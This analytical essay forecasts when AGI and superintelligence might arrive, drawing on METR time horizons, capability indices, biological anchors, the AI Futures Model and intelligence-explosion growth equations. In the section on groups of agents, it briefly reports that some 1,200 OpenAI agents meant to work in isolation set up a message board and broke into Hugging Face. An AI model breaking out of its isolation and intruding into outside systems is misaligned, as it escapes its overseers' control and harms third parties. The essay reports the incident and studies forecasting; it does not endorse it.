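METR treats time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that the best systems fail. Estimating the task length at which a system succeeds half the time requires both successes and failures. If a system solves almost every task, its true horizon could be slightly or far beyond the longest ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. The set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of 26 of them are estimates because METR had timed people on just five.

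METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but AI remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

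Requiring a higher success rate shortens an AI's time horizon, because the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. If its 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the gap is 2.4 doublings, or 7 to 15 months of growth. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about four minutes. Fitted curves are least accurate at the extremes, so this figure only roughly indicates how far the system was from working unsupervised for a day.

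### Scores without a human scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids saturation by combining many benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each AI system, much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. Easy benchmarks rank the older systems and hard ones rank the newer systems, while results from systems tested on both make it possible to place them all on one scale. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167.

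Epoch AI estimates that frontier models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of the index. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doublings every 130 and 111 days respectively, close to the middle of METR's range.

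However, no score on the index corresponds to AGI. If growth stays at 14 points a year, AI in 2030 will score about 213, but a forecaster can't tell from that score whether such a system could run a laboratory. The rule of thumb doesn't solve this, because it comes from systems with horizons of hours and the forecaster needs to apply it to horizons of months or years.

A single benchmark can't give a date for AGI, and AI systems reach the top scores on the fastest-moving ones within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests AI in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software through which an AI receives the problem and acts on it, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On the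 same day, the same system scored 99.9% with a different harness that included memory management designed by OpenAI. Comparing 0.5% with 99.9% would therefore combine the effects of progress in AI and a change of harness.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors across the wider FrontierMath collection and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. That is 42 problems, compared with two or three at launch, so the correction explains little of the rise. However, these problems have checkable answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning.

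### Horizons on real research work

Companies have begun to publish how often AI agents complete the tasks their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. In one breakdown, the success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves AI systems to users.

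Naam calculates from such data that AI completes 80% of real tasks at Google only when they are about 9 minutes long. The equivalent length at OpenAI is 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests. Converting index scores into METR-style horizons gives values 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap comes from the human comparison, because METR uses generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in a particular codebase might finish the same task up to ten times faster.

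If real-world horizons grew as fast as benchmark horizons, the 33-fold gap between them would matter little for a forecast about 2060. Real-world horizons would lag by about five doublings, which take 15 months at the fast rate and 2.7 years at the slow one. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's published percentages suggest why people can disagree about this. Fitting a METR-style curve to its two task lengths gives these rough values:

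| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time | One working year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | end of 2030 |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months | 2046 |

Agents became much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. Both rows are calculated from the same four percentages, but their dates for year-long tasks are about 16 years apart. The calculation uses only two dates and two groups of tasks, so 2046 isn't a serious forecast. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But if current systems fall short of AGI because they are unreliable, a benchmark trend at 50% success could make AGI look much closer than it is.

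This method gives the right date only if progress carries over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. It may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, for example, so there are few examples to train on. Gains on checkable tasks might still carry over, as gains in mathematics and programming partly have to general research assistance. The most relevant evidence is the failure rate on open-ended work, but the published data cover less than a year.

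### Anchoring on the brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and gave weight to several "biological anchors", each a different guess about what training has to match:

| Anchor | What training has to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to adulthood, about 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
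| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

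The last 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. An AI that gets feedback only at the end of each attempt needs a whole attempt for every lesson, so if attempts are a thousand times longer, training takes about a thousand times more compute.

Cotra projected hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and the most a developer would spend. She had a probability distribution for how much computing power it would take to train transformative AI, and she took the chance of it arriving by a given year to be the share of that distribution a developer could afford by then. Her median estimate was 2050, with roughly a 20% chance that it would still not exist in 2100.

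In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. She had lowered the bar to AI that could automate AI research, since such a system might soon develop the remaining capabilities, and she had come to think short-horizon training was more likely to be enough. Her new forecast gave a 60% chance by 2050, which still left 40% for later dates.

The AI Futures Project describes two later models that use compute requirements of this kind and also account for AI speeding up research. Tom Davidson's model gave 2040 when he built it and now gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he assumed. Epoch AI's GATE model gives 2034.

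Taken literally, the lifetime anchor has already proved too low, because Grok 4 used about 500 times its 10²⁴ FLOP and was not AGI. The evolution anchor may stay out of reach for a long time. If training compute grows by seven to eight orders of magnitude before 2060, as the limits on chips and spending suggest, the largest run will use about 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining six or seven orders of magnitude needed to reach the anchor. That would take 13 to 15 years from 2020 at a threefold gain per year, or 34 to 40 years at a 1.5-fold gain.

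Comparison with the brain works only if compute is what AI lacks and researchers can find an algorithm that uses it well. Evolution produced general intelligence with at most that much computation, though a laboratory would also need something like the environments in which animals evolved. Someone who thinks AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet can accept every number in the table and still expect AGI to arrive after 2060.

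### Simulating the automation of research

The AI Futures Model starts from METR's trend but relates time horizons to effective compute rather than calendar time, so slower growth in chips or staff slows progress. AI that helps with research makes effective compute grow faster, which speeds progress up. The forecasters enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity and run the model many times to produce a distribution of dates.

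It has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which can do without human researchers. Getting there requires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, which falls between human-level AI and superintelligence, AI improves itself with little human help.

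In December 2025, Lifland's version of the model gave a median date of late 2030 for an automated coder. He pushed this back to mid-2032, partly because data might run short. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time was late 2029.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had brought his date forward to mid-2028 and Lifland had brought his forward by a similar amount. Both had shortened their estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. That second change was a judgement about the required threshold, which no measurement could have settled.

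The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relies less on that judgement. Its preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the date would be about May 2029.

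The uplift method has its own weakness, because it relies heavily on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. The group thinks Anthropic's staff surveys are probably biased upwards. It argues that a constant bias would leave the growth rate mostly intact, but the bias is constant only if employees' enthusiasm has not grown along with the technology.

In August the group also made its condition clearer, and its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. A forecast that assumes only "continued effort" allows for pauses of a few months and ordinary regulation, so its dates should be somewhat later than the group's.

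In November the dates moved again after METR's review of Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

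All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They give TED-AI, the group's top-expert milestone, a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. When they keep only the simulated histories that match the new acceleration, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Including an estimate of the smaller acceleration in May makes the median later, because the acceleration grew more slowly from May to November than in most of those histories. Simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

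Moving a forecast this far on one report is risky. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also warns that its index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the redacted data.

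The statistical step adds another uncertainty. When actual events fall in the outer 4% of a model's predictions, the model may have given the right history too little weight, or its structure may be wrong. Keeping only the histories that match is the right response in the first case, but in the second those histories match for the wrong reasons and are little help in predicting what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no strong conclusion. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

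Knowing when the automated coder will arrive is not enough to date AGI. The model mainly estimates how much AI can speed up research on AI software, and its developers say they translate this into general abilities only very roughly. An AI could replace every programmer at a company and still be poor at negotiating or managing people. The model implies that AGI would follow soon after the automated coder because it assumes that automated researchers would quickly fix such weaknesses.

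### The years after 2045

These methods are least informative about late dates. In most of their scenarios AGI arrives by the mid-2030s, and in the rest a trend breaks. A time-horizon graph doesn't show what happens after a trend breaks, such as how long researchers would take to replace a method that had stopped working.

The late dates in published forecasts therefore come largely from judgement. A smooth curve through Lifland's median of mid-2032 and his 90th percentile of 2085 leaves about a 15% chance that an automated coder will still not exist in 2060. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the model overconfident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. If the chance of one being built were 5% in each year after that, his remaining 20% would shrink to about 6% by 2060. At 2% a year, it would shrink to 12%.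 The model provides no way to choose between these rates, because both apply to a world in which its central assumptions have already failed.

Trend data therefore mainly help us estimate the chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI. Evidence from late 2026 is a reason to raise that estimate, but AI's unreliable performance on real research work is the main reason for caution. If current methods are not enough, the chance that AGI still doesn't exist in 2060 depends on what the obstacle is and how long it could last.

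## How long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could take

Forecasters can estimate when superintelligence will arrive by adding the superhuman gap, the time between AGI and superintelligence, to their date for AGI. If the gap is a year or two, almost all the chance that superintelligence is still missing in 2060 comes from AGI arriving late or never. If the gap is 30 years, superintelligence could still be missing in 2060 even if AGI arrives in 2030. The best-known argument for a short gap is that AI could take over AI research.

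### Good's argument as an equation

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it applies to the step from human-level AI only if human-level AI can also do AI research well enough to start the process. The argument also doesn't account for how hard each improvement is to find. A machine twice as good at research will not speed up progress if the next improvement is four times as hard.

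A version of the equation that Davidson used to count AI research in his prior includes both effects:

dA/dt = k · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, roughly how much a given amount of computing can achieve. L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

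While people do the research, L doesn't depend on A. Once AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones. If L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth then accelerates only if λ is greater than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1.

When β equals 1, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast better software currently doubles the efficiency of training. From that starting point, two values of r give very different results:

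| Doubling | Time taken if r = 1.39 | Time taken if r = 0.825 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.3 months |
| Tenth | 0.4 months | 13.4 months |
| All ten | 18 months | 6.9 years |

With r at 1.39, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 19 months, though nobody expects that to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that it would require the "generation time", the time for one trip around the feedback loop, to fall towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by a fixed date.

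Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every generation of AI needed a three-month run, ten generations would take two and a half years. Developers could go faster by repeatedly improving the same model instead of retraining it from scratch. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt that the step to superintelligence would take only days, but it is not a reason to expect it to take decades.

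### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research inputs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that r is above 1 if quality grew faster. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. But two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and one goes as low as 0.38.

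Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The 17-month figure depends on more than r, though. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but lengthens the time from 17 months to 32.

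In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated an r of 0.825 for computer chess, the area of software with the best data. They warn that simply dividing growth rates probably overestimates the returns to chess research substantially. Their estimate implies that progress would fizzle out, although chess programs may be a poor guide to AI in general.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident. They find that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, in which case the first fully automated researchers could create dramatically better AI within months without more chips. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this kind of growth as plausible but the evidence as inconclusive. Davidson also co-wrote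 Chan and colleagues' paper, so the estimates are not fully independent.

Existing estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some software advances, such as the transformer, help much more at large scale. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on the extra chips, which would make the estimates too high. They could be too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Most also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of researchers, although one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could.

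Both columns of the earlier table assume a fixed stock of chips. But developers will keep buying chips, and more chips can run more AI researchers. The next table shows how long 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement in software, would take with and without growth in compute. It again assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The growth rate of 1.45-fold a year is the slow pace that spending limits might impose after the early 2030s.

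| r | Compute fixed | Compute grows 1.45-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 19 months | 14 months |
| 1 | 7.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.825 | 30 years | 7.6 years |
| 0.5 | more than 900 years | 28 years |

The millionfold requirement is made up, because nobody knows how much software has to improve between AGI and superintelligence. Even so, the table shows that an r slightly below 1 doesn't imply a gap of decades, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the effect of every new chip.

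*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two other feedback loops that could speed up progress. In one, research in each sector speeds up research in others, and in the other, higher economic output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. The infinity is an artefact, as in the simpler equation, but the six years indicate how fast change would be in the model. The paper builds on earlier work, including Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, one of the first formal models of the process.

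### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. In a model by Bostrom, for example, intelligence first doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence. He compares them to a 1960 model of world population that fitted past growth well but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

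His main evidence is that research gets harder. He cites the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the productivity of semiconductor research had fallen 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, continued only because the industry put about 18 times as much effort into it. The productivity of drug research has fallen in a similar way. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

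These findings show that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1. Over 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. That is probably too high for labour alone, because the measure of effort includes spending on equipment. But it means chip research could have accelerated dramatically if better chips had provided additional researchers. Because the industry had to hire people instead, progress stayed roughly exponential.

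Riley Harris lists Thorstad's other reasons for doubt in a summary of his paper for the Effective Altruism Forum. A single component that is hard to improve could hold back the rest, and physical or financial limits could slow progress. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in performance on problems such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

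One reader of Harris's summary objected that standard growth models predict accelerating growth despite strongly diminishing returns, if AI can do most economically useful tasks and economic output can pay for more AI workers. Another commenter defended Thorstad, pointing out that he gives diminishing returns as only one of several reasons to demand a strong positive argument, and that he finds the arguments by Chalmers and Bostrom too weak.

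Thorstad's demand is reasonable for the claim he criticises, that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But the threshold for superintelligence may be much lower, and reaching it may not require acceleration. Thorstad calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would grow a thousandfold in 20 years. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that the step to superintelligence will take only a few months, but a much weaker reason to expect it to last beyond 2060.

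### Chips, leftover tasks and uneven abilities

A million additional AI researchers would achieve little if they spent most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines this question using data on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

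Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If labs responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, AI labour could largely make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58.

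Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments have become more expensive, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would produce no extra progress. If the elasticity is below 1, software alone can produce an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

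The choice between the two versions matters a great deal, and 27 data points are too few to settle it. The second version also relies on a rough assumption that labs always used a third as much compute for research as for training, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. AI researchers might also relax the constraint by finding better ways to predict large-scale results from small experiments.

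If compute is the bottleneck, the gap depends on when AGI arrives. Suppose superintelligence needs 1,000 times the training compute of the first AGI and software stops improving. Developers would need about five years at the rate compute is expected to grow over the next few years, but about 19 at the slower rate expected later.

Tasks that only people can do would also limit the speed-up. If people still had to do 5% of the work at their current speed, automating the other 95% could make research at most 20 times faster. That limit would still allow 20 years of progress in one year.

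Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up some parts of its own development more than others, which could cause "growth spurts" that end early. For example, suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before.

A more serious obstacle for superintelligence is that AI may get much better at AI research without getting much better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that is vastly superhuman at programming and mathematics but ordinary at work whose results are slow or expensive to check,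 such as much of biology. That AI would not meet the standard of "virtually every cognitive task".

A system built to score well on benchmarks might still discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. It is hard to say how likely this is, but a forecaster who expects a long gap between AGI and superintelligence probably has to think it unlikely.

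### How much AI speeds up AI research today

Anthropic says that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, as Chan and colleagues note. Claude leads work if it completes it by itself with only broad human oversight. The number is self-reported, and it doesn't directly measure how much faster research becomes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

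Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether feedback of this kind is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiplied the return to research, which they put at 1; the increase in research effort for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index; and the number of points gained from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. The product must exceed 1 for the acceleration to continue, which requires each point on the index to raise research effort by at least 15%.

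They estimate that the actual increase is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make programmers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, the increase would be only 4% per point.

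However, the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. They also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below their 9%. Their conclusion that feedback is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but using the tenfold estimate would reverse it.

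They also believe that the feedback is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. METR later found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which is also consistent with stronger feedback. But the pace could double once without continuing to rise. Ramez Naam also finds OpenAI's data on real research tasks less impressive, because the length of the tasks that agents complete reliably has grown slowly.

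In 2026, better AI speeds up AI research only weakly, but this is limited evidence for a long gap between AGI and superintelligence. People still do or direct most AI research, so an improvement in AI raises total research effort by a smaller proportion. Once AI research is fully automated, total effort could rise in proportion to the improvement.

AI research may also be automated before AGI arrives. Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research earlier than most other work, because the research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers a large competitive advantage. The acceleration in AI progress could then be well under way when AI reaches human level in other fields, which would shorten the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

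### More copies, faster copies and groups of agents

Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues describe three routes from AGI besides self-improvement: larger versions of the same system, a new kind of AI, and large groups of agents working together. Developers could pursue several at once.

Groups of AI agents might be the fastest route from human-level AI to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though this estimate could be off by about a factor of ten either way.

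This may be enough to meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts in perhaps a tenth of the time. The 20 million copies would be 1,000 times as many workers as a team of 20,000 people, but they would get in each other's way. If λ were 0.5, they would work about 32 times as fast as the human team, which is more than enough. If λ were 0.3, they would work only eight times as fast and narrowly miss the standard.

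The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. If the first AGI cost 1,000 times as much, OpenAI could run only 20,000 copies. That would delay this route by about five years if running costs keep falling fourfold a year.

Quality is a bigger problem. Copies of one system share its weaknesses, so adding more of them doesn't help with a task that every copy fails. An AGI that matches the median professional might also be unable to replace top experts, however many copies a company runs. Some evidence suggests that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation set up a message board and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But a short project with clear goals is much easier than directing ten years of research.

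*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence. A human-level AI running 100 times as fast could do a century of thinking in a year, but it would make the same kinds of mistakes and still have to wait for physical experiments. It might count as superintelligent under a definition based on how quickly a problem gets solved, but it would have more trouble meeting Bostrom's, which requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains.

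### Which gaps would matter for 2060

If r is well above 1 and chips don't limit research, the gap is likely to last from a few months to about 3 years. An r close to 1, or a first AGI that is expensive to run, suggests a gap of 3 to 10 years. If large experiments are essential, 5 to 20 years is more plausible, and the gap would be toward the longer end if AGI arrives after growth in compute has slowed. A gap of more than 20 years requires a larger obstacle, such as an r near 0.5 or an important ability that current methods can't improve.

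To affect the forecast, the gap has to be longer than the time left between AGI and 2060. The table combines several fixed gaps with the AGI dates from the earlier compute calculation, in which the yearly chance of AGI is 13.5% until the end of 2031 and 3.5% after that:

| Gap between AGI and superintelligence | Chance of no superintelligence before 2060 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| 2 years | 19% |
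| 5 years | 21% |
| 10 years | 26% |
| 20 years | 36% |
| 30 years | 65% |

Whether the gap is two years or five makes very little difference, although it would matter a lot to anyone preparing for superintelligence. The table may understate the effect of longer gaps because it treats the gap and the date of AGI as unrelated. If AGI arrives late because AI research is unusually hard, the gap will probably be longer too.

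Few forecasters would be confident about exactly how long the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence will be. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a gap of two years, 20% to ten years and 10% to 30 years. The chance of no superintelligence before 2060 is then 25%, seven percentage points higher than with no gap. About two-thirds of that increase comes from the 10% chance of a 30-year gap.

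## Why progress could stall for decades while work continues

Scarce chips and increasingly difficult research would slow progress towards superintelligence. Some researchers expect a worse problem. They think AI lacks an ability that more work of the same kind will never produce. If they are right, progress could stall for decades even while companies keep funding the work.

If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2035, an obstacle would have to delay it by about 25 years for it to still be missing in 2060. So for each argument that progress could stall, the likely length of the delay matters as much as whether the obstacle is real.

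### Whether current methods are enough

Developers train a large neural network to predict human-written text, improve it with reinforcement learning, and freeze it before release. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this method won't reach AGI as it stands. The systems can't keep learning from their work, their working memory is limited, and they still make poor decisions in interactive settings. How long the delay lasts depends on whether researchers can add the missing abilities to existing systems or have to start again. Many researchers are already working on such additions, but Genewein and colleagues consider a completely new kind of AI nearly impossible to predict.

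Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In his view, text leaves out most of what a child or an animal learns by watching the physical world and acting in it. He favours "world models", which learn to predict the results of actions, largely from video. He has also argued that language models are bound to fail at long tasks because they produce one token at a time and any token can introduce an error. If each step has a chance e of an error that ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

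(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, that is 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

The formula is correct, but e can fall, because a system that notices and repairs its mistakes makes fewer fatal ones. The 50% time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If the number of steps in a task is proportional to the time a person needs for it, e fell about 270-fold in three years. LeCun's point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, since a superintelligence would have to reason well about physical things. But he thinks human-level AI is possible and has founded a company to build world models. If he is right about what is missing, the delay will last as long as the research on world models, which has already begun.

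The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus worries more about reliability. He argues that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data, fail unpredictably on others, and state falsehoods as confidently as truths. He has long recommended combining them with explicit rules and symbols. Developers have partly done this by giving AI systems programming tools and proof checkers, which suggests that at least some of the remedy can be added to existing systems. But reliability is still a problem, and if that of OpenAI's agents kept improving only as slowly as it did in 2026, AGI might not arrive until the 2040s.

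Some unreliability may come from the way AI systems learn. Genewein and colleagues list "self-delusion" as one such problem. Suppose a system learns from transcripts in which doctors make confident diagnoses after reading test results that the transcripts leave out. The system learns to make equally confident diagnoses without the results, and may then treat its own diagnosis as evidence that the test results supported it. More transcripts wouldn't solve this, but letting the system order tests and see the results might. Genewein and colleagues find that such problems have eased with newer systems, but don't know whether the improvement will continue.

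### Learning from too much data

A stronger case for a delay of decades is based on how slowly AI learns. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence requires the ability to learn quickly from little data, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills can't replace that ability. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league. That is over 2,500 times the roughly 23 years of practice a person would get by playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35.

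Computers can easily generate practice games, but they can't generate real psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, and few recordings of either exist. Many jobs also change too fast for a system that learns slowly to keep up. Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

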